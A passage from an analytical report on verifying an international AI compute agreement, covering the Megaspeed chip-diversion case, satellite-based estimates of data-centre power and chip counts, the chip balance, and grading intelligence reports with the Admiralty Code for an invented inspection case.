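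The rest may have been in storage, like the boxed servers that Huang described to the Senate. That happens when a data centre isn't ready, but it is expensive. At the average price in the customs data, about $34,000 a chip, 50,000 idle chips would tie up $1.7 billion for a company that earns money by renting them out.

The incriminating explanation is that the chips went on to China. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said they held no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. This is suspicious, but Megaspeed worked through affiliates with names such as Speedmatrix and MSFusion, so an operator might not have known whose servers it was hosting.

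The Shanghai rack is more direct evidence that restricted chips reached a site linked to Megaspeed's founder. In 2024 Megaspeed used a rendering of that site to describe its largest data centre to investors. But TechSpot reports no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there, and a rack of this type holds 72 chips, about 0.14% of the gap.

The chips might also be in an unlisted data centre in Southeast Asia that rents them to Chinese customers over the internet. American rules allowed this at the time, but the data centre could still count as undeclared compute under an AI agreement.

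Nvidia's account has changed as reporters asked more questions. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, and that the American government had told it that it did not need to cut Megaspeed off. That statement is odd because Nvidia now says it had banned Megaspeed five months earlier. In December 2025 it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found.

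The November 2025 imports also came after the ban, so either other sellers were supplying Megaspeed or the ban was not working. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips and verify its compliance with export controls. Liang (2026) notes in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the whereabouts of Megaspeed's sole director are unclear and that the company has kept journalists out of its registered address.

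None of the investigations has publicly established where the missing chips are. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The department does not say in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

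In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and they barred her from returning. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

A verification body would have enough evidence here to demand an explanation and a physical count, but not to conclude that Megaspeed holds 50,000 undeclared chips, because the discrepancy is much better documented than the chips' location. The promised inventory could resolve most of the matter if it listed every serial number and inspectors checked those numbers against Nvidia's sales records, then switched on a random sample of the machines. A total of 136,000 alone would be very little help, since it could include dummies like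 those in the Supermicro case.

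## The inspectors' own inferences from imagery, power and chip counts

In the invented case, the fifth item of evidence is the verification body's own estimate that the building draws 25 to 40 MW. This is an inference, because the body's staff have not been inside the building. An analyst who has studied a photograph of the roof has no more direct evidence of the chips than a reporter who has stood at the gate. Yet beside a state's claim and two newspaper stories, the estimate looks like the one solid fact in the file, because it gives a numerical range and comes from trained staff.

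The analysts also have a stake in their estimates. The draft treaty limits the number of challenge inspections, so a team that wants one for a building it suspects has a reason to make its case look strong. A body that has already accused a state will be reluctant to lower its estimate. Someone other than the analysts should therefore check the estimate as they would any other source, by asking what the analysts could observe, what they stood to gain, and how often similar estimates have been right.

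### From a rooftop to a chip count

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub, which opened in November 2025, is the most detailed public attempt at such estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the steps its staff use to estimate a chip count from a satellite image, each of which adds its own error.

Inspectors start by recognising the building. An AI data centre usually has cooling units on its roof or around its walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Many factories have one or two of these, but the combination is distinctive. Epoch AI usually has some information about where to look, though, which inspectors would lack for a building that nobody has written about. For example, Epoch AI learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon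 site it already knew in Indiana.

The analysts then count the cooling units and, if the image is sharp enough (30 centimetres per pixel or better), the fans on each unit. They estimate each unit's cooling capacity from its type and the number and size of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the estimate was 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow given in a permit for the same building implies about 212 MW.

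That result depends on identifying the type of unit correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. An error that only doubled the estimate would have been harder to notice.

Two formulas lead from cooling to power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

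facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by the IT power. Epoch AI sets peak PUE at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

The satellite estimate is of power capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that, according to Epoch AI. If the cooling equipment in the invented case implies a capacity of 25 to 40 MW, the building could consume an average of 15 to 32 MW, so a bill showing an average of 20 MW would not contradict the estimate.

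To get from power to chips, the analyst turns Epoch AI's power formula round:

number of chips = facility power / (power per chip × system overhead × PUE)

With the system overhead factor of 1.82 from Epoch AI's older dataset and a PUE of 1.4, each 700-watt H100 accounts for 1,784 watts of facility power. At that rate, 25 MW would run about 14,000 H100s and 40 MW about 22,400.

But the chips may not be H100s. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, Epoch AI estimates 769,000 H100-equivalents on 636 MW of IT power, or about 830 watts each. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 on 170 MW for a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips, or about 2,100 watts each. The same building therefore gives very different answers:

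| Chips assumed | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents at 25 MW | H100-equivalents at 40 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Nvidia, as at Fairwater Atlanta | 830 watts | 22,000 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,274 watts | 14,000 | 22,400 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 2,100 watts | 8,500 | 13,600 |

The chip range is wider than the power range, with a top about four times its bottom, compared with 1.6 times for power. The lowest chip figure is under the threshold of 10,000, so the power estimate is consistent with hypothesis D, an AI cluster too small to declare, if the chips are Huawei's and the building's power is at the low end of the range. The imported chips would also match the power estimate better if they were Huawei's, because 12,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, the amount in the trade database, would need about 35 MW, which is all of the building's power. The easiest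 next step is to check which chip model is listed in the import record.

Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the site's owner was buying a quarter earlier. Inspectors can't do this if they don't know who owns the building. Even a leaked chip count can be misread, because each of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" contains two B200 processors. People in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 chips" usually mean 50,000 processors, but a reader who takes them literally will count 100,000.

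The last step is to guess what the chips are doing. Epoch AI used coloured traces on the cooling fans as one sign that buildings at Horinger were operating. The traces appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments while the blades turn. Epoch AI also looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. These are good signs that a building is running, but they don't distinguish AI computing from cryptocurrency mining, which also needs cooling and staff.

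Backup generators might help inspectors tell a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data center. A miner who loses power loses only some income, so a long row of generators would be evidence against a state's claim that the site is a mine. The absence of generators would be weaker evidence, because some of the largest AI sites now have far less backup power than they use at their peak. Judging a site's purpose from the outside has misled analysts before. In 1998, American analysts suspected a nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, but inspectors who later went there found empty tunnels.

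### How accurate the estimates have been

Cooling product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had some other reference figure, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's prediction was between 77% and 118% of that figure.

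That range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference figures, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. Epoch AI also estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is more useful to an inspector. In the invented case, the inspectors' range is 25 to 40 MW, and a factor of 1.4 either side of its middle gives a wider range of roughly 23 to 44 MW. If the inspectors' errors are like Epoch AI's and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure will be outside their range more than a third of the time.

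Other evidence narrows the range at well-documented sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, some from direct reports of capacity and others from its own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147. Inspectors looking at an undeclared building might have only the cooling units as evidence.

Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's Horinger site depends heavily on the share of server racks in use, which satellites cannot measure. Epoch assumes a share of about 76%, because that is the reported rate for the surrounding development zone, and arrives at 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate would fall to about 53,000 if Huawei had filled only half of its racks and rise to about 101,000 if it had filled 95%.

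Epoch AI's forecasts can also be compared with its later estimates. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five American sites would pass 1,000 MW of facility power during 2026. Epoch AI's December 2026 estimates, with its average allowance of 30% for cooling and other overheads, put Amazon's New Carlisle site, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene above that level and Microsoft's site near Atlanta at about 830 MW. No Meta site is among the five largest, although Epoch AI had expected Meta's Prometheus to pass 1,000 MW in May. This is a respectable record for forecasts of construction, but only meter readings could show whether the estimates of current power are right.

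### Ajman and Colossus from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two known sites with what companies and utilities said about them. Its author previously worked on satellite analysis for Epoch AI's hub, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch AI's methods.

The developer Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed earth, which supports the announcement. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April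 it moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

The images are strong evidence that the April announcement was premature. They can't establish whether Khazna meant to mislead anyone, because it may have used "steel structures" to mean something else. They also can't show whether Khazna will fill the halls with chips, because a hall looks the same from above whether it is full or empty.

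The second case is Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has 200,000 chips. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation on the site looks about the same size, so the study infers that it has a similar capacity, which is consistent with the utility's later plan to supply another 150 MW. The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists correctly calls that range consistent with the published figure, but at 1,500 watts a chip it covers anything from 130,000 to 330,000 chips.

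Counting objects outdoors worked better. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, while the available permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Comparing the site with the permits required no estimates, because the turbines could be counted in the photographs and the permits stated a number. However, the April photographs were taken from an aeroplane, and a state trying to hide a site could refuse overflights.

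The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown data centres or monitoring finished ones. Images taken before the roof goes on are useful because the layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned. In the invented case, the inspectors should therefore buy archived images of the building as well as new ones.

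### Where detection stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of satellite detection near 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of the cooling equipment a cluster of that size needs. The cluster fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but requires an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

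An operator can cool a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The main test behind the 10 MW limit used a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to classify buildings as data centres or not. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Because the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

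Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were 20 sites, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If there were 100, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%. An inspectorate would also need to know how often the program raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, it would produce 100 false leads in a country with 100,000 large buildings.

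All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. An owner could put the cluster inside a large factory that already has cooling towers, which would remove the mismatch between the building and its cooling. Some data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside even when nobody is trying to hide them. Epoch AI's model doesn't work for Amazon's standard design for this reason, although one such site can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They concede that their limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

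A detection limit in megawatts also corresponds to more computing power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. If 10 MW supports 10,000 H100-equivalents now, it would support about 26,000 after two years at that pace. If satellites got no better at finding 10 MW buildings, they would miss clusters with more and more computing power.

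Distributed training, which splits one run between several sites, makes undeclared compute harder to detect. Google has already trained Gemini models across multiple data centres with fast links between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split between 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes and below the satellite limit. They expect a state determined to cheat to tolerate the loss of efficiency, because a government could afford the run even if it cost 30% more.

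The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later found that its own draft treaty was vulnerable to this. The ban on splitting clusters was hard to enforce because an owner caught with one small cluster could deny that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, which led to the treaty's separate memory limit. MIRI estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. The cheater would also need five times as many sites, which means tens of thousands, with technicians visiting each one.

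That estimate extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. If it is roughly right, satellites would do little to help find the network. MIRI relies on registering nearly all chips at the start, on technicians who might report what they see, and on inspections that could link one site to the rest.

### The chip balance

An inspectorate can also look for hidden chips without knowing where to point a satellite. The chip balance is the number of chips produced minus the number located, with the remainder treated as unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI's data assigns 15.7 million to named owners:

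20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to owners in China whom the data does not name individually, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They call the units chips, but their total closely matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives for sales up to the end of 2025. The figures therefore probably measure computing capacity, and the number of physical chips may differ.

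The method is weak because it subtracts one large uncertain number from another. A 5% error in 20.2 million is about a million H100-equivalents, enough for ten clusters of 100,000 or a hundred at the 10,000 threshold. That error alone means the remainder could be from 3.5 to 5.5 million, so a state could hide a very large cluster within the margin of error.

Even an error of 5% is optimistic for public data. Chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI works from revenue, prices and analysts' estimates. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. The total should be somewhat more accurate than these estimates for particular chips and periods, since some of the errors cancel out. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents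 for Google's own chips alone.

The number of chips "traced to an owner" is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among companies using their disclosures, analysts' reports and media coverage, and nobody has counted the chips in the companies' buildings. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, so these must be either among the chips not traced to an owner or still listed under a buyer who no longer has them.

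Epoch AI derives the owners' holdings largely from its sales figures, so if it overestimates sales, it will tend to overestimate holdings too. Part of the error then cancels when holdings are subtracted from sales. Inspectors who counted chips on site would measure holdings much more accurately, but any error in the production estimate would carry over in full to the remainder.

Chips can take weeks or months to go from the seller to a working data centre. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, and so estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025. An inspector comparing the two totals would therefore have found about 4 million missing even if every owner had been honest.

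Both the hub's recorded capacity and the total it is compared with have grown since then. The hub listed 13 sites at its launch and 96 in December 2026, when their IT power came to 15,100 MW. Epoch AI now estimates that the hub covers 46% of the total, up from 15%. The 90% interval is 30% to 79%, so the hub could be missing between 21% and 70% of the total.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. It also estimates that the manufacturer Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. If total sales grew at the same 2.5-fold rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, and a 5% error in that total would be 2.5 million.

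### Tracking chips instead of finding buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, although they would use both methods. First, small sites are hard to find, and hundreds of existing data centres have enough power to run a few thousand hidden chips. Second, chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would find no AI chips in most of them. Some of these data centres would also house secret government networks. Third, fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch.

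The argument is convincing for chips not yet made. An inspectorate that records each chip's serial number at the factory does not have to estimate production from a company's revenue, and it can ask the registered holder to show it any chip on the list. For chips sold before the agreement, it would still have to rely on old sales records, declarations and searches.

If sales kept growing at their recent rate, those older chips would soon be a minority, since about 60% of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2026 would date from that year alone. But an agreement that limits AI might well cut production, and the older chips would then remain a large share of the total. They could also become more useful to a cheater as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that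 rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train when an agreement begins would take about 1,100 two years later, and those would draw less than 2 MW.

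## Grading a source and grading its report

Satellites are unlikely to reveal a cluster that draws less than 2 MW, so inspectors looking for one would depend heavily on what people tell them. Intelligence services depend on informants in the same way, and many label each report with the Admiralty Code. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. The analyst who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the content. A colleague who sees "B2" on the file then knows roughly how far to trust the report without learning the source's name.

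The letter in a grade stands for source reliability, or how far an analyst can trust the source given its record and access. The number stands for information credibility, or how likely the report is to be true given its content and its fit with other evidence. Suppose an accountant who has given inspectors five genuine invoices now reports 200,000 AI chips in a building whose power line can carry 5 MW. She is still a reliable source, but her report isn't credible, because 5 MW would run only a few thousand chips.

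Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the official descriptions of the six steps on each scale. In shortened form, they are:

| Letter | Label | What the analyst thinks of the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about its authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, and a perfect record |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts, but right most of the time |
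| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt, but has been right before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but has been right before |
| E | Unreliable | Untrustworthy and incompetent, with a record of false reports |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

| Number | Label | How the report compares with other information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it |
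| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but fits the other information on the subject |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, but agrees with some of the other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed and possible, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

F and 6 are not the lowest grades. They mean that the analyst doesn't know.

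NATO's rules tell analysts to set the letter and the number independently. Otherwise an analyst might rate a weak report too highly because its source is trusted, or throw away a true report because it came from a known liar. The two grades will still often match, because reports from reliable sources are more often true. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, adds that when an analyst has no other information, the source's record is the best guide to whether the report is true.

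A false story can also look credible because it fits what analysts already believe, as the Iraqi informant Curveball's account of mobile weapons laboratories did before the 2003 war.

### The invented case, graded

The state that calls its 30 MW building a cryptocurrency mine is hard to grade. Suppose it has declared nine clusters, and inspectors found all nine exactly as described. On that record it deserves an A or a B. But it knew that inspectors would visit those sites, so lying about them would have been pointless, and it has much more to lose from the truth about this building. The code has only one letter to cover both the source's record and its interest in the matter, and C is a compromise between them. Samet suggests keeping separate reliability ratings for different kinds of information from the same source. The state could then have an A for declared sites and an F for undeclared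 ones.

The state's claim gets a 3, because the estimated power draw fits a mine but the official in the newspaper contradicts the claim. The power draw would also fit an AI cluster. The code has no way to record that a piece of evidence fits two rival explanations equally well.

The import record is hard to grade because it has two possible sources. The database firm may copy customs forms accurately enough to earn a B, but the shell company supplies the details on the form, and a company with no history gets an F. The grade should be the shell company's, because a lie would start there.

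With no other information about the shipment, the table's descriptions make the record a 4, "doubtfully true". But NATO's 2003 standard assigns a 6 to new information that analysts can't compare with any known pattern of behaviour. According to research that Icard reviews, people treat grades 1 to 3 as favourable, 4 and 5 as unfavourable, and 6 as neutral. A 4 would therefore count against the import record only because nobody else had reported the shipment, so 6 is fairer. Either number applies only to the claim that the chips entered the country.

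The first newspaper may have an excellent record, but its claim about what is in the building comes from an unnamed official. If the inspectors know nothing about this official, the letter is F. The claim fits the power estimate and conflicts with the state's account, so the number is 3. The second newspaper repeats the first, so its story gets the same grade. An analyst who mistook the second story for independent confirmation would raise the number for both stories to 1.

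The verification body's own power estimate is awkward to grade because the graders work with the people who made it. If its errors are like Epoch AI's, the range of 25 to 40 MW would miss the true figure more than a third of the time, so it deserves about a 3. The same photograph supports the looser claim that the building draws more than 10 MW, which is almost certain and deserves a better number. The analyst therefore has to record which claim the grade applies to. As a source, a team with Epoch AI's record might be a C. Few teams would give themselves an F, but the rules require one for a new team whose estimates nobody has checked.

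| Item | Whom the letter describes | Grade | A grade another analyst might defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The building is a cryptocurrency mine | The state | C3 | B3, on its record with declared sites |
| 2. A shell company imported chips worth 12,000 H100-equivalents | The shell company | F6 | B4, if the letter describes the database firm |
| 3. AI training is taking place in the building | The unnamed official | F3 | B3, if the letter describes the newspaper |
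| 4. The same claim, repeated | The same official | F3 | B1, if the analyst misses the repetition |
| 5. The building draws 25 to 40 MW | The body's own analysts | C3 | F3, if nobody has checked their estimates |

### How officers assign the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed the grades that American officers had given to reports during army field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of the 695 that had both a letter and a number, 608 (87%) had them at the same position on their scales, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 518 (75%) were B2. Of the rest, 75 had a better letter than number and 12 had the reverse.

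An analyst should expect some of that matching if reliable sources send true reports. But Icard lists the combinations that the officers never used, including A5, E1 and F with any number from 1 to 5. An officer with those habits would have graded the newspaper official F6 instead of F3, and readers would not have learned that the official's claim fitted the power estimate.

The large number of B2s is harder to defend. The exercises may have produced mostly good reports, but a reader who guessed B2 every time would have been right three times out of four. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how intelligence analysts work, suggested in 2019 that B2 is the safest grade to assign because it presents the report as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical. An inspector who has to defend a grade before a council of governments would feel more pressure to choose a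 safe one than an officer on an exercise.

In a later study, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the instructor's answers. According to Samet, the officers disagreed with the instructor about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on credibility. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not help. The instructor's answers were not necessarily correct, but such frequent disagreement means that a report's credibility grade depends heavily on who assigned it.

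### How readers interpret the grades

Samet tested whether readers understand the grades the same way. The participants were 37 US Army captains near the end of a course for intelligence officers, and 21 of them had used the scales before. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart.

In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps. Each camp had a report predicting that it would be the target, and the two reports differed only in their grades. For example, one might be A3 and the other C1, so the first had the better source (the letter) and the second had the better credibility (the number, which the Army then called "accuracy"). Over 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain chose the report with the better letter most of the time in both sessions.

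The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each combination of grades was true. Their average estimate was 81% for B2 and 60% for C3. They gave 75% to a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1), but only 38% to an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5). A one-step drop in credibility lowered the estimate by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 for reliability.

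The credibility number influenced readers about twice as much as the reliability letter did, and in Baker and Mace's study officers disagreed most with the instructor about the number. An inspectorate with little time for training would therefore gain more from practice at grading credibility than from practice at grading reliability.

The captains agreed much more on the order of the grades than on their meaning. When they ranked the 25 combinations, the average correlation between any two captains was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But one captain took "possibly true" (a grade of 3) to mean a 40% chance, and another took it to mean 80%. If the threshold for asking a government about a building were 50%, a report graded 3 would lead the second captain to ask but not the first.

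Individual captains also contradicted themselves. In about a third of their choices between the camps, they had either given the two grades equal probabilities or given the higher probability to the report they rejected.

When they had to guess the letter from the number or the number from the letter, 27 of the 37 expected the two to match, and only 10 treated them as unrelated. When Samet asked directly, 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently. The rule may therefore require something most people can't do alone. A simple remedy is to have one analyst grade the source without reading the report and another grade the report without knowing the source.

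In more recent experiments, participants saw grades with no report attached. In the first, 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) rated from 0 to 100 how likely a report with a given pair of grades was to be accurate. They also rated how informative and trustworthy it would be, and how likely they would be to use it. In the second, 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States did the same.

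The analysts thought an E1 report more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but the difference was small. It disappeared when the grades were less extreme (A3 against C1, or C5 against E3), and the public showed no clear preference in any of these comparisons. Both groups rated the A5 report as more trustworthy than the E1 report, although they were asked about the information, not the source. In both experiments, people were more willing to use a report if they thought it was accurate.

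These results are much weaker evidence than Samet's that readers put credibility first. One possible reason is that Samet's captains were considering a concrete event, an attack on a camp. Inspectors would also be considering a concrete claim, so the older study may be a better guide to their behavior, despite its small sample.

The newer experiments also cast doubt on a finding from 2023. Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu asked 57 analysts to rate the same grades twice, and found that their answers changed more when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. But the scoring method tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, and people tend to give those answers for matched grades such as A1 and E5.

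The finding disappeared under a new scoring method. Participants were now most consistent on partly matched grades such as A3, and the same was true when the researchers rescored the 2023 data. But the new method has a slight bias of its own, because it penalises extreme answers. A fairer test is to compare grades that readers place near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for the matched grade C3, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, which are mismatched. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Mismatched grades may be somewhat harder to read consistently, but the evidence is weak.

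### Whether better grades mean truer reports

All these experiments measured whether people assign or read grades consistently, but analysts could be consistent and still be wrong. A verification body would care more about whether B2 reports prove true more often than C3 reports. To find out, it would need a record of graded reports and of what inspectors later discovered.

Suppose 80% of B2 reports and 60% of C3 reports are true, which is close to what Samet's captains assumed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the body would need to find out whether about 80 reports of each grade were true. This could take a long time, because the draft treaty caps challenge inspections at 20 a year for each country. The record would also be lopsided, because inspectors would follow up the reports with the best grades first and might never learn whether the others were true.

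Declared sites would allow a quicker test. Before a routine visit, analysts could grade any reports they had about the site's chips, then compare them with the inspectors' count. The result would probably make the code look better than it is, because nobody has much reason to spread false reports about a building that inspectors are about to enter. But if B2 reports were no more accurate than C3 reports even at these sites, the body would know not to rely on the difference between the two grades.

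The body could also test whether its analysts' confidence in their estimates is accurate. In *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters*, a 1967 US Army report, image interpreters rated how confident they were in what they had reported. Those who received feedback on their results gave more accurate ratings than a control group that received none, but their ratings were still generally inaccurate after two practice sessions. Analysts who estimate a building's power draw from its rooftop do similar work, and most would get less feedback because the true power draw of a suspected building usually stays unknown.

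### Replacing the code or keeping it

Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single estimate of how likely the report is to be true. The organisation would still record each source's reliability, and would use that record to manage its sources and help set the estimate. "A 70% chance" leaves much less room for interpretation than "possibly true". It also makes the grader's accuracy easy to check, since about 70% of the reports with that estimate should turn out to be true. Samet expected it to be very difficult to train people to meet that standard.

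Irwin and Mandel also favour a numerical estimate of accuracy, and add a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves before they settle on a number. For the import record, useful questions would be who filled in the form and what that person would gain from a false entry. An analyst who had to answer them would find it hard to overlook that the database firm never saw the chips. But a set of questions can fail to improve the grades, as Baker and Mace's flow chart did.

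A single probability, like the code's number, can also lead an analyst to count the same evidence twice. The official's claim got a 3 partly because it fits the power estimate, so combining the claim with that estimate later would count the estimate again. Before turning grades into likelihood ratios, the body would therefore need to judge each report without using the rest of the file.

Icard's formal logic for revising beliefs keeps both scales but gives priority to credibility. The analyst first grades the report's credibility, then adjusts that grade up or down according to the source's reliability. This order is based on evidence that officers already give more weight to credibility, but that evidence doesn't establish that they are right to do so. Two analysts who disagree about the initial credibility grade will also usually still disagree after the adjustment.

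Putting credibility first is risky when the event would be a surprise. Suppose a state has a spotless record, and an engineer with access to a building reports a hidden cluster there. The report contradicts everything else on file, so its credibility rating is 5. If the source's reliability can only adjust that rating, the engineer's access may count for too little, although it is the best reason to take the report seriously.

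Icard also describes a way to classify reports by whether the content is true, false or indeterminate, and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. This scheme separates an honest mistake from a lie, and ranks the honest mistake above a true statement from a source who meant to deceive. That ranking may suit an agency deciding which informants to keep, but inspectors looking for chips would rather have the true statement. They also can't classify a report this way until they know whether it is true.

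The best argument for the Admiralty Code is that it is quick and many governments' analysts already know it. An inspectorate would recruit staff from several countries and receive reports from their intelligence services, so a shared shorthand would save time. The letter also lets a service indicate how good a source is without identifying a whistleblower. Separate grades for source and report also preserve information that a single number loses. A reader might give both an A5 and an E1 a 50% chance of being true, but an inspector should ask the A5's trusted source how it knows, whereas for the E1 the inspector can ignore the source and examine the confirmation.

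The code doesn't have to be precise to offer these advantages, so the body could use it to sort and pass on reports without basing an accusation on it. For any report that might lead to an inspection, the analyst could add a probability for one exact claim and one sentence naming the person who claims to have seen the chips. If the name must stay secret, the sentence could describe that person's access instead. The unnamed official's F3 would then come with a note that nobody knows whether the official has ever been inside the building.

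## When separate reports are independent evidence

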